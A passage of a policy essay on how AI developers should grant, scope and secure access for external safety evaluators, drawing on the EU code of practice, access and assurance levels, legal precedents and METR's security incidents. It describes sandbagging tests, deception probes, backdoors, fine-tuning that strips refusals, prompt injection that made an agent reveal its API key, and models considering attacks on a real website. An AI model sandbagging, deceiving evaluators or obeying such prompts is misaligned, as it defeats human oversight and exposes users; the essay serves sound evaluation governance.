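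Donors are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman's earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman suggests that readers would be suspicious if the companies were BP and Shell. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. After the first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The second essay appeared on 3 December 2026, and there seems to be no published reply yet.

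The pattern shows a possible motive, but it doesn't show that any donor has influenced a finding. A donor's influence depends on the size of the grant, its conditions and whether the evaluator could survive without it. Excluding every evaluator whose donors own AI shares would remove many nonprofits and leave evaluation to firms that developers pay directly, whose conflict of interest is plainer. Disclosure is the better rule. An evaluator could name each donor who supplies more than a tenth of its budget and state what it knows about that donor's holdings in AI developers.

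### Separating ties from opinions

Some critics object to evaluators' beliefs as well as their funders. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and its donors have spent heavily on reducing risks from advanced AI. Some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing groups were too close to the leading developers.

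A lead outside investigator of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing helps METR's case, but a good rule would also depend on when talks about the board seat began, as it would for a job.

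Sympathy with effective altruism does not tie anyone to a particular developer. Some people in the movement work at AI companies, and others want those companies to slow down. At most, sympathy with the movement is a sign that a person takes the dangers of AI seriously. A developer that excluded evaluators on that ground would remove many of the pessimists and keep an evaluator who had decided in advance that the dangers were imaginary. A rule on donors' holdings can address the financial complaint without mentioning effective altruism, since it applies equally to an effective altruist with Anthropic shares and a venture capitalist who funds a sceptical think tank.

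The same approach works for other criteria. The figures in this table are illustrations, not established standards.

| Subject | A rule to publish and apply | Wording that invites exclusion by viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Two published evaluations in the same risk area, or a pass on a set test task | "Recognised thought leader" |
| Staff | Nobody who signs the conclusions left the developer within the past year or is discussing a job there | "Free of any perceived bias" |
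| Rival developers | No other frontier developer has a majority, a board seat or a veto | "Commercially neutral" |
| Donors | Names and known AI holdings of those who give over a tenth of the budget | "No ideological funding" |
| Conduct | No proven breach of confidentiality in the past five years | "Responsible" or "constructive" |

The test task matters because a new evaluator may have nothing to publish until someone gives it access. The AI Office chose participants for its July workshop partly on the quality of their thought leadership in AI governance. That criterion is harmless for gathering advice, but as a condition of access it would favour people whose opinions the selector already respects. METR's policy is to judge its own conflicts of interest by whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after learning the full details. An evaluator can usefully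 apply that standard to itself, but it would let a developer reject any evaluator the developer distrusts.

### Rivals, universities and foreign governments

An evaluator controlled by a rival may judge a model harshly for commercial reasons, and it may pass secrets to the rival. A developer therefore has good grounds to refuse it anything that is not public. But where competition law gives applicants any claim to access, it favours competitors, so refusing all access could be risky. The developer can reduce that risk by letting the rival's evaluator buy the same API access as any other customer. Developers could still agree to review each other's models, as Elon Musk suggested in September.

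A university group may have excellent researchers but nobody in charge of security. The Digital Services Act handles this sensibly by requiring security to match the data requested. A developer could likewise admit the group on its expertise and independence, and set security conditions for each level of access. The group could then start with API queries and work on sensitive material only inside the developer's systems. If evaluators had to meet security conditions to qualify at all, the group would lose even low-risk access.

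National institutes raise foreign policy questions that a company is badly placed to answer. Britain's institute already tests American models before release, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). A developer should rely on government decisions, such as sanctions, export controls and formal agreements, rather than run its own foreign policy. It could also presume that members of the international network of AI institutes are eligible. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

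The developer could rebut the presumption, because membership does not show that an institute is secure. If it admitted the British institute and turned away the Kenyan one, it would have to point to a relevant difference, such as a law that obliges an institute to share what it learns with its country's intelligence services. It would also have to check whether the same concern applies to the British institute.

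### When there are too few places

A developer can give API accounts to many evaluators, but it can host only a few inside the company, because each needs supervision and staff time. It could also easily refuse an evaluator by claiming to be full. American telephone regulators faced this problem in the 1990s, when they made local phone companies house rivals' equipment in their exchange buildings. The companies had to allot space on a first-come, first-served basis. A company that turned a rival away for lack of room had to give the state regulator detailed floor plans and let the rival tour the whole building within ten days.

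A developer that turns away an applicant for lack of capacity should have to state how many embedded evaluators it already hosts, how much staff time each one takes, and which access levels are full. An independent person could check this statement without revealing secrets to the applicant. The developer should also have to offer the applicant a lower access level that still has room.

First come, first served works better for allocating equipment than for choosing evaluators, because organisations already in touch with a developer would hear of a vacancy first. A public call with a closing date would fix that, and the EU code of practice gives a call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. If too many qualified evaluators respond, ranking them by score would give great weight to tiny differences and to the scorer's preferences. Drawing lots is harder to manipulate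 but might fill every place with specialists in the same risk.

A developer could sort applicants by risk area and then draw lots. Suppose it has four places and eleven qualified applicants. It could set aside one place each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and draw lots among the applicants qualified in each area. The fourth could go to an organisation that has never worked with the developer. Each place might last a year, with a public waiting list. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations and to include differing viewpoints, but a developer that picked the viewpoints itself could choose its mildest critics. This method would bring in some variety without giving the developer that choice.

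## Specifying what the access covers: API, fine-tuning and weights

A developer can give two evaluators equal status but very different access. One may get a customer account two weeks early, while the other can retrain the model and read the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. Their contracts must define what the developer supplies before anyone can judge whether $50,000 is a reasonable price for "access" or whether the developer has treated the two evaluators alike.

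### Testing the model from outside

An account on the public API is the shallowest form of access, which shows how the product responds to customers. An evaluator can, for example, send 500 requests for help with writing malicious software and count the refusals, but cannot tell what caused them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which draws on a review of seven AI companies' policies, notes that companies can also restrict accounts and block certain requests.

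Developers often surround a model with classifiers, separate programs that screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. An evaluator who can switch the classifiers off can measure how much of the protection comes from them and how much from the model. Suppose the product answers 5 of 500 harmful requests with the classifiers on and 200 with them off. An attacker who learns to evade the classifiers will then get far more help than an evaluator would expect from testing only with them on.

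The model may also be able to answer the 300 requests that it still refuses. An evaluator can find out with a helpful-only version, for example by setting it 50 hacking exercises on an isolated network and counting how many it completes. If it tries all 50 and fails, it probably lacks the skill. Brundage and colleagues note that setting an upper limit on a system's risk depends on testing it without guardrails, since guardrails can fail.

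The next form is the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It can help an evaluator find out why a model failed, including whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. For example, an evaluator can tell the model that the developer will remove its skill at arithmetic if it scores above 50% on an arithmetic test. If the score falls and the reasoning mentions the threat, the evaluator has good evidence of sandbagging. The fall would be hard to explain from the score alone. However, a model's written reasoning can leave things out, so reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than reasoning that does.

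Access to earlier checkpoints lets evaluators find out when a behaviour appeared. They can run the same deception test on checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of safety training to see whether the training reduced deception or the model showed little to begin with. Earlier checkpoints also give evaluators a chance to catch problems like the Hugging Face incident, which, as Apollo Research points out, arose well before the final checkpoint.

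### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning shows how well a model's safeguards survive further training. An evaluator can train the model on 200 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then send the original 500 requests again. If the refusals disappear, the developer's claim that the model refuses such requests holds only for the unaltered version. For this test, the developer has to let the evaluator fine-tune on harmful examples without the usual content filter.

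Evaluators who test for rare behaviour also benefit from log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send requests needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, because the chance of never seeing it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 0.05. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This covers only one wording of the answer, but it can still save much time and computing.

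With activations, an evaluator can look for signs of deception that do not appear in the text. In one test, the evaluator instructs the model to make some statements truthfully and others falsely, records the activations, and trains a small program, known as a probe, to tell the two apart. The evaluator then applies the probe to the model's answers about its own conduct. The probe can make mistakes, but it may catch a lie that reads like an honest answer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this depth of access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. Gradients measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. An evaluator can use them to search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards instead of guessing.

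A copy of the full weights lets an evaluator do all of this without the developer's help, and repeat it after the developer retires the model. It also allows attacks that the developer's interface does not support. To measure fairly directly what a thief could do, an evaluator could give a team the weights, a fixed computing budget and two weeks, and see how many safeguards the team removes. A developer can offer most of the same functions on its own servers, where a leak is less likely, so an evaluator who wants a copy should have to name the test that requires it.

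Internal records and staff provide evidence about the company that no test of a model can. Suppose a developer claims that its safety team can block a release. An evaluator can look up the last ten releases in the decision log and interview the people who approved them. If the team objected to two and the company launched both the next day, the claim is false, even if both models turned out to be safe.

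### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups most of these forms into three access levels. Each level combines access to the model with information and time.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | API, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the software picks each token, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and the classifiers themselves |
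| Training data | Topics included and excluded, areas of safety training | Same as AL1 | Adds a detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| Deployment | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Adds tool configurations and settings for generating answers | Adds the design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Adds a detailed description of methods | Adds full reports and transcripts |
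| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of filters | Same as AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's results. Even AL1 provides much more than an early customer account, including a helpful-only version and the chain of thought. No level requires a copy of the weights, because the developer can supply the AL3 functions through an API.

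A developer may offer different levels of access in different rows, and more access in one row can sometimes make up for less in another. Log-probabilities, for example, give a more precise estimate from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the rows do not fully substitute for one another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find through black-box access, even with the full training data. Full transcripts are also of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read them.

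### How the levels relate to the EU code

The three levels are an interpretation of the EU's code of practice. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, information, time, computing and engineering support. Model access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 extends these resources to independent external evaluators. They must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

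The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper matches AL1 to best practice, the approach developers generally accept as best. It matches AL2 to the state of the art because some developers have already offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities. It classes AL3 as more innovative because, as of January 2026, the authors knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

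Where Appendix 3.4 is vague, the paper draws on other parts of the code. For example, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give some evaluators free access to the helpful-only version and its chain of thought after release, unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe. The authors reason that evaluators should also get both before release, because the security risk is about the same.

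AL1 is probably too low as a general minimum, though. The glossary defines "appropriate" by its purpose, so industry-standard access falls short if evaluators cannot use it to answer the question. The code's first recital adds that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the methods of the attackers they are concerned with, and lists fine-tuning among the techniques. If those attackers could fine-tune the model, an evaluator with AL1 access could not run the required test. The paper warns that best practice may not be enough to comply. Appendix 3.2 is a good starting point for an evaluator who wants fine-tuning access from a signatory.

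The contract should also define when the 20 days start. If the developer's API doesn't work until day eight, the evaluator loses more than a third of its time, so the 20 days should start when the evaluator has successfully run an agreed test request. Because developers can keep changing a model until launch, the contract should name the checkpoint and state which later changes entitle the evaluator to more time.

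### What developers provide

Developers' published policies promise no particular form of access. Charnock and colleagues report in their September paper on embedded assessments that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". They add that most outside evaluations have given no access to developers' live internal systems.

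In the January survey of public reports, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had only black-box access and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No developer appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes deeper access, with several versions of their classifiers and details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. Private arrangements may have been better than the public reports show.

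The embedded programmes that developers announced in the autumn do not fit neatly into any of the three levels, because an embedded evaluator may read decision logs and interview staff but have no access to the model's activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme falls short of Sam Altman's pledge but plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord.

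The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks embedded evaluators to be open about the nature of their access. A contract could let the evaluator do this by publishing a completed version of the table above, including the rows for any access it did not receive.

### How much assurance the access supports

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence the evaluator's conclusions deserve.

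An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks and uses roughly AL1 access, written statements from the company and some interviews. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit could easily miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out, and the auditor would have to take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

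An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It adds grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, and interviews across the company. The auditor also examines the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor then repeats some of the company's own evaluations and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and selective reporting, but could still miss a secret training run.

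AAL-3 involves several years of continuous monitoring, white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything. An auditor could then confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to cheat, and they add surprise inspections and checks for hardware tampering. This level is meant to provide the confidence that governments would need to verify a treaty. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

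AL3, a level of access to a model, is easy to confuse with AAL-3, a level of assurance about a company. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model can study its activations in detail but may have no right to ask whether the company is running a more dangerous model elsewhere. Without staff interviews and decision records, the evaluator could not give even AAL-2 assurance about the company. A contract that specifies "level 3" should therefore name the scheme.

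### From access to evidence

Even very deep access can produce results that support no useful conclusion. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, makes this point in its title. Leading developers had just committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and the article discusses how to ensure that the results are useful.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations as experiments and asking what each one measured and which claims that supports. Batalis gives the example of a biology paper that finds less of a protein in treated cells and concludes that the treatment suppresses its production, when the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that fails 50 hacking exercises may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have given it the wrong tools.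 Software bugs can also make a model look less capable than it is, so Appendix 3.4 includes engineering support for finding them.

Developers can also give evaluators information without the evidence needed to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company risks its reputation if such a statement is false, but an evaluator can check the statement only by seeing the results. Drafters should therefore first identify the claim that the evaluator has to test, then specify the access that the test requires.

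### Defining access by claim or by list

A contract could promise enough access to check a particular claim, which is harder to evade than a list of interfaces. Suppose a contract lists API access to a helpful-only model for 20 business days, and the developer then limits the evaluator to 100 requests a day. The developer has kept its promise, but with only 2,000 requests, the evaluator has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing a dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. The developer could also supply a helpful-only version of an older, weaker model. Either tactic would breach a promise of enough access to check that the new model gives such answers less than once in 10,000 attempts.

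Similarly, patent owners' FRAND undertakings cover whatever patents turn out to be essential to the standard, so an owner cannot escape the obligation by leaving a patent off a list. Applying this approach to model access is an inference, but it would also cover kinds of access that nobody thought of when the parties signed. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, also takes this approach by requiring enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation.

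Tying access to a developer's claims has a weakness, because the developer has to state those claims and can reduce its duty by claiming less. If it says only that it takes safety seriously, evaluators have nothing to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

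The contract itself should therefore set out the claims. One source is the report that signatories of the EU code must send to the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must justify in detail treating the model's risks as acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. An evaluator could test many of those statements. Where no test could settle a claim, the contract can require access to the evidence the developer relied on and let the evaluator report how strong it is.

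A list is better when the parties need a quick answer. An evaluator can find out within an hour whether log-probabilities are available, whereas a dispute about whether access was "enough" may need an expert and continue after the launch. The developer's engineers can also build and secure listed interfaces in advance. Lists also make developers easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers with the requirements in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5.

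The best contract would combine a promise by the developer to give enough access to test each named claim with a schedule of the access that both sides presume to be enough. If the evaluator described a test that the schedule did not allow, the developer would have five business days to provide the missing access or another way to obtain equally good evidence.

To test a claim that safeguards survive fine-tuning, the schedule might give the evaluator AL2 access to the release checkpoint, 100,000 requests and 25 business days. An evaluator who then asked for gradients would have to explain which attack needed them. The developer could offer to run that attack on its own servers while the evaluator watched, provided the evaluator chose the settings and received the complete results.

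## Setting security conditions that do not amount to a refusal

A developer can accept an evaluator's whole access schedule and still keep the evaluator out with one security clause. For example, the clause might require every member of a university group to hold a government security clearance, which takes months to get and is usually unavailable to foreign researchers. That requirement might be reasonable if the group wants a copy of the weights, but it is unreasonable if the group wants an API account.

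Outsiders find security clauses hard to judge because the developer knows its weak points and can say that explaining them would help attackers. In the Android Auto case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a threat to a platform's security can justify a refusal. A drafter still needs a way to tell a real threat from a pretext. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with car repairs and dangerous drugs.

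### Car repairs and the secure gateway

Mechanics find faults in a modern car by plugging a tool into its diagnostic port. EU law requires carmakers to give independent repairers unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access to the data. FCA Italy, now part of Stellantis, put a "secure gateway" in front of the port, so independent repairers had to register, pay for a subscription and connect to the company's server. Two repair chains, ATU and Carglass, challenged this in a German court. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data for Independent Vehicle Repairers* (2023) reports that Stellantis defended the gateway as necessary under UN cybersecurity rules for vehicles.

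The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Carglass* (2023). EU law listed the conditions a carmaker could set, and neither registration nor an online connection was on the list. The UN rules made no difference, because they expressly do not affect laws on access to vehicle data. The court did not say which security measures a carmaker could use instead. According to Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways*, people in the industry read the ruling as a ban on any measure that made independent repairers' access even slightly harder.

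Carmakers therefore had a duty to protect cars from hackers but few lawful ways to do so at the port. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since 23 June 2026, addresses this by matching the checks to what the repairer wants to do. A repairer can read fault codes without a check. For most other reading, the carmaker may verify the tool. Resetting a service light or calibrating a sensor changes the car, so the carmaker may also verify the repair business and ask for proof of liability insurance. The carmaker may require a continuous online connection only for lasting changes to the car's software or settings, and may check the individual mechanic only when the job involves reprogramming.

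The regulation also limits how strict the checks can be. A carmaker cannot demand more security from an outside toolmaker than from its own tools, suppliers and organisation. Its measures must be necessary and proportionate, and it may guard against future threats only if it can demonstrate their probability and impact. It must explain its security requirements unless doing so would reveal trade secrets or a confidential security strategy. If it suspends access after an incident, it must send its reasons and evidence to the public authority that approves vehicles. The authority then has ten days to review the suspension and can have access restored.

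These rules are too new to show results. Noerr expects the disputes to continue, but over whether a particular measure stays within the limits.

### Samples of dangerous drugs

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic drug needs samples of the original to compare with its own version. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some dangerous drugs, such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to be sold only under a restricted safety programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* describes the complaint that brand-name companies used these programmes to deny samples to generic makers. An earlier report from the same service, *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017), gives the opposing view that the programmes are rare, and that the FDA restricts distribution only when it would otherwise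 keep the drug off the market. Both sides could be right, since a company can use a programme that protects patients as an excuse to withhold samples.

The CREATES Act of 2019 lets the FDA, instead of the seller, decide whether a buyer's safety precautions are adequate. A generic maker that wants samples of a restricted drug first asks the FDA for an authorisation. If it plans to test the drug on people, it must show that it will protect them about as well as the drug's safety programme would. The FDA has 120 days to answer. Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020) explains that the brand-name company must then deliver enough of the drug on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms" within 31 days of receiving both the request and the authorisation.

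The Act defines those terms as a non-discriminatory price no higher than the list price to wholesalers, timely delivery, and no additional conditions. The ban on additional conditions stops the seller from adding safety demands after the FDA has approved the generic maker's precautions. If the seller still refuses, the generic maker can sue. The FDA notes that if the generic maker wins, the court orders the sale and awards it legal costs, and may also impose a financial penalty. In return, the Act shields the seller from liability if the generic maker fails to handle the drug safely.

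Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations since the Act passed and denied only two. Nearly all the applicants that received a decision therefore satisfied a neutral regulator, although companies with poor precautions may not have applied. The figures do not show how many applicants then received their samples, or how quickly.

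No public authority appears to approve evaluators' security in this way, and the scores that the EU's AI Office has proposed cover only qualification and independence. A contract could instead name an independent security firm to do this. Once the firm confirmed that an evaluator had the agreed safeguards for an access level, the developer could not add its own conditions. The timetable would have to be shorter than the one for drugs, which can run to five months. The firm could approve evaluators once a year, before any particular model was ready for testing.

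### Four questions for any security condition

The two regimes suggest a test for the security conditions in an access contract. Applying that test to AI is an inference, because both regimes rest on statutes that require sharing, and no such statute covers most evaluators.

1. Is the risk specific? The developer should name what an attacker could take or do, and explain how the evaluator's access would help.
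2. Does the condition reduce that risk?
3. Is there a less restrictive way to reduce it about as much?
4. Do the developer's own staff and contractors face the same condition when they have the same access?

The developer should have to answer, since it has most of the information. If an answer is too sensitive for the evaluator to see, a neutral security expert could read it instead.

Whether the university group should need security clearances depends on the access it wants. If it wants only an API account, it cannot download the weights, so clearances would not reduce the risk of theft. They might slightly reduce the risk that a member shares the account, but a login that works only from the university's network would do so with less burden on the group. The developer's contractors probably use the same API without clearances. The condition therefore fails. If the group wants the weights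 on its own server, the risk of theft is specific and serious, screening reduces it, and the developer may well screen its own engineers who handle weights. The remaining question would be whether a government clearance is necessary or an ordinary background check is enough.

A developer can fairly ask an evaluator for an outside audit that it does not require of each employee. It can monitor its employees' laptops and dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, but it has no such control over an evaluator's network. The developer should have to explain what difference between evaluators and staff justifies the extra demand.

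A reasonable condition can also become a refusal through delay. If the developer takes six weeks to check an evaluator's safeguards and then launches the model, the evaluator has no chance to test it before launch. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the check.

### Which access creates which risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the report with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Its matrix rates how much each form of access contributes to each security risk. This table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none.

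| Form of access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Bypassing safeguards | Real-world misuse | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium |
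| Training data | – | High | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that form of access. It does not mean that the attack is likely, or that it would succeed against good safeguards. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. A developer therefore cannot justify a refusal just by pointing to a "high" in the matrix, and would still have to answer the four questions.

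### Stolen credentials

The best evidence on this risk is METR's detailed account of its two security incidents in 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written most of the app that controlled them, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR.

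METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and is used to odd error messages. It was not paying for the credits, so it had no bill to alert it, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. But the researcher had no access to sensitive models, which limited the damage.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried logging in with stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a database search tool with a bug that could expose unpublished results. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some from sensitive ones. The hackers probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent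 security researcher found it and reported it to METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward.

METR already held a SOC 2 Type I certificate before either incident. To issue one, an auditor checks the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date, not how well people follow them in the months afterwards. A developer that asks only for such a certificate may therefore learn little about an evaluator's daily practice.

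Specific controls would do more. The developer could issue keys that expire, stop working above a spending limit, and work only from the evaluator's approved network. The evaluator could keep sensitive results in a separate system with no public connection. These measures address what went wrong and would hardly affect an evaluation. Some of them depend on the developer, because an evaluator cannot cap spending on a key unless the developer's system allows it. Refusing API access altogether would fail the test, because developers keep selling to paying customers whose keys are stolen.

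### Helpful-only and fine-tuned models

A stolen key does far more harm if it opens a helpful-only model, because a criminal could then ask for help with malicious software without first defeating the safeguards. The RUSI matrix has no separate row for helpful-only models, so its ratings for queries probably understate this risk. METR puts keys to models without the usual safeguards in the same sensitive category as keys to unreleased models.

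A developer can reasonably require named users, physical security keys and a test environment with no internet connection. Isolation also protects outsiders. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it invented a business as a target and then found that the name matched a real website. In a small fraction of cases, the models considered attacking that site. But isolation also prevents the evaluator from seeing how a model behaves on the live internet. A developer should not, however, block dangerous topics on a helpful-only model, because that would defeat the model's purpose.

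An evaluator with fine-tuning access, or someone who has broken into its account, could plant a backdoor, which would be a serious danger if the altered model could reach customers. The developer can prevent this by giving the evaluator a separate copy on the developer's own servers and deleting it afterwards, with almost no effect on the test. A developer that refused fine-tuning for fear of sabotage would therefore be ignoring a less restrictive solution. The altered copy may still lack safeguards, so it needs the same protection as a helpful-only model.

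### Theft of weights and trade secrets

A developer that hosts tests of a model's internals can protect the weights by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic announced controls of this kind on its own systems in May 2025, so an evaluator working there would have little reason to object to them in principle.

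Activations are bulky as well. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token, saving them all at two bytes each takes two megabytes per token. A million tokens would take two terabytes, as much as the weights, so the same limit would stop the evaluator from downloading them. The evaluator could still train its lie-detecting probe on the developer's servers and download only the probe and its scores, which might take up a few megabytes. A developer that imposes the speed limit should also provide enough computing power for this analysis.

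Trade secrets are harder to contain because people can remember them. The RUSI matrix rates training data "high" for helping a rival copy the developer's methods, and an evaluator who reads meeting minutes may learn what the company plans to build next. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions against such leaks. Only researchers working on a model can see its output, and staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions. The policy also warns against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because the denial reveals information too.

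Hurel and colleagues suggest "IP non-compete clauses", which a drafter should keep narrow. A clause that stops evaluators from using a developer's secrets to build a competing model addresses a specific risk. Barring the whole organisation from testing rivals' models for two years would reduce leaks only a little more than METR's kind of separation, and it could put a specialist evaluator out of business. A long ban on evaluators' staff joining a competitor is also hard to defend in California, where the law voids most such bans.

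### What the safeguards cost the evaluation

For the most sensitive documents and code, a developer can provide a room on its premises. American patent litigation offers a precedent, because experts often have to inspect an opponent's secret source code. The standard order of the federal court for northern California provides for a secured computer without internet access in a secured room. The owner of the code may watch the experts, but only to make sure that they do not copy it. An access contract could use the same rule to stop a developer from studying how the evaluator works. The evaluator still has to travel to the room, and it loses flexible hours and the use of its own tools. This arrangement suits reading a decision log much better than running 100,000 automated requests.

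For tests on the model's internals, the evaluator can send code that the developer runs on its own servers, so the weights stay in place. But waiting for approval can ruin a test. Suppose an evaluator has 20 working days of eight hours each and needs the result of each experiment to design the next. It can run only 20 experiments if each approval takes a day, compared with about 160 if each takes an hour. The developer should therefore approve types of experiment in advance and let the code run automatically. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the code ran on the right model, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights that an independent expert has checked.

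Logging helps catch thieves, but it can also show the developer every question in the test, and the developer could then train its next model to pass. The EU's rules for cars deal with a similar problem by having the toolmaker, not the carmaker, keep the records. The carmaker can see them only for listed reasons, such as suspected serious misuse, and cannot use them for anything else. In an AI evaluation, an independent custodian could keep the prompts and answers while the developer saw only the account, time, network address and volume of use. The volume alone would probably have revealed the theft of METR's credits. With a helpful-only model, however, even a few answers could do harm, so the custodian would also have to scan the content for signs of misuse.

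Staff screening takes time and may exclude good people, especially foreign nationals. METR already checks backgrounds and references when it hires. A developer could accept an evaluator's own checks for API work and screen further only the people who will see model internals or trade secrets. If the developer excludes someone because of nationality, it should be able to cite an export control or another law, or show that it applies the same rule to its own staff.

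Hurel and colleagues list technical controls, including secure processing environments and the automatic expiry of credentials, and make developers responsible for all of them. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contractual measures and most of the procedural ones, such as security training. This division seems right because the developer controls the systems.

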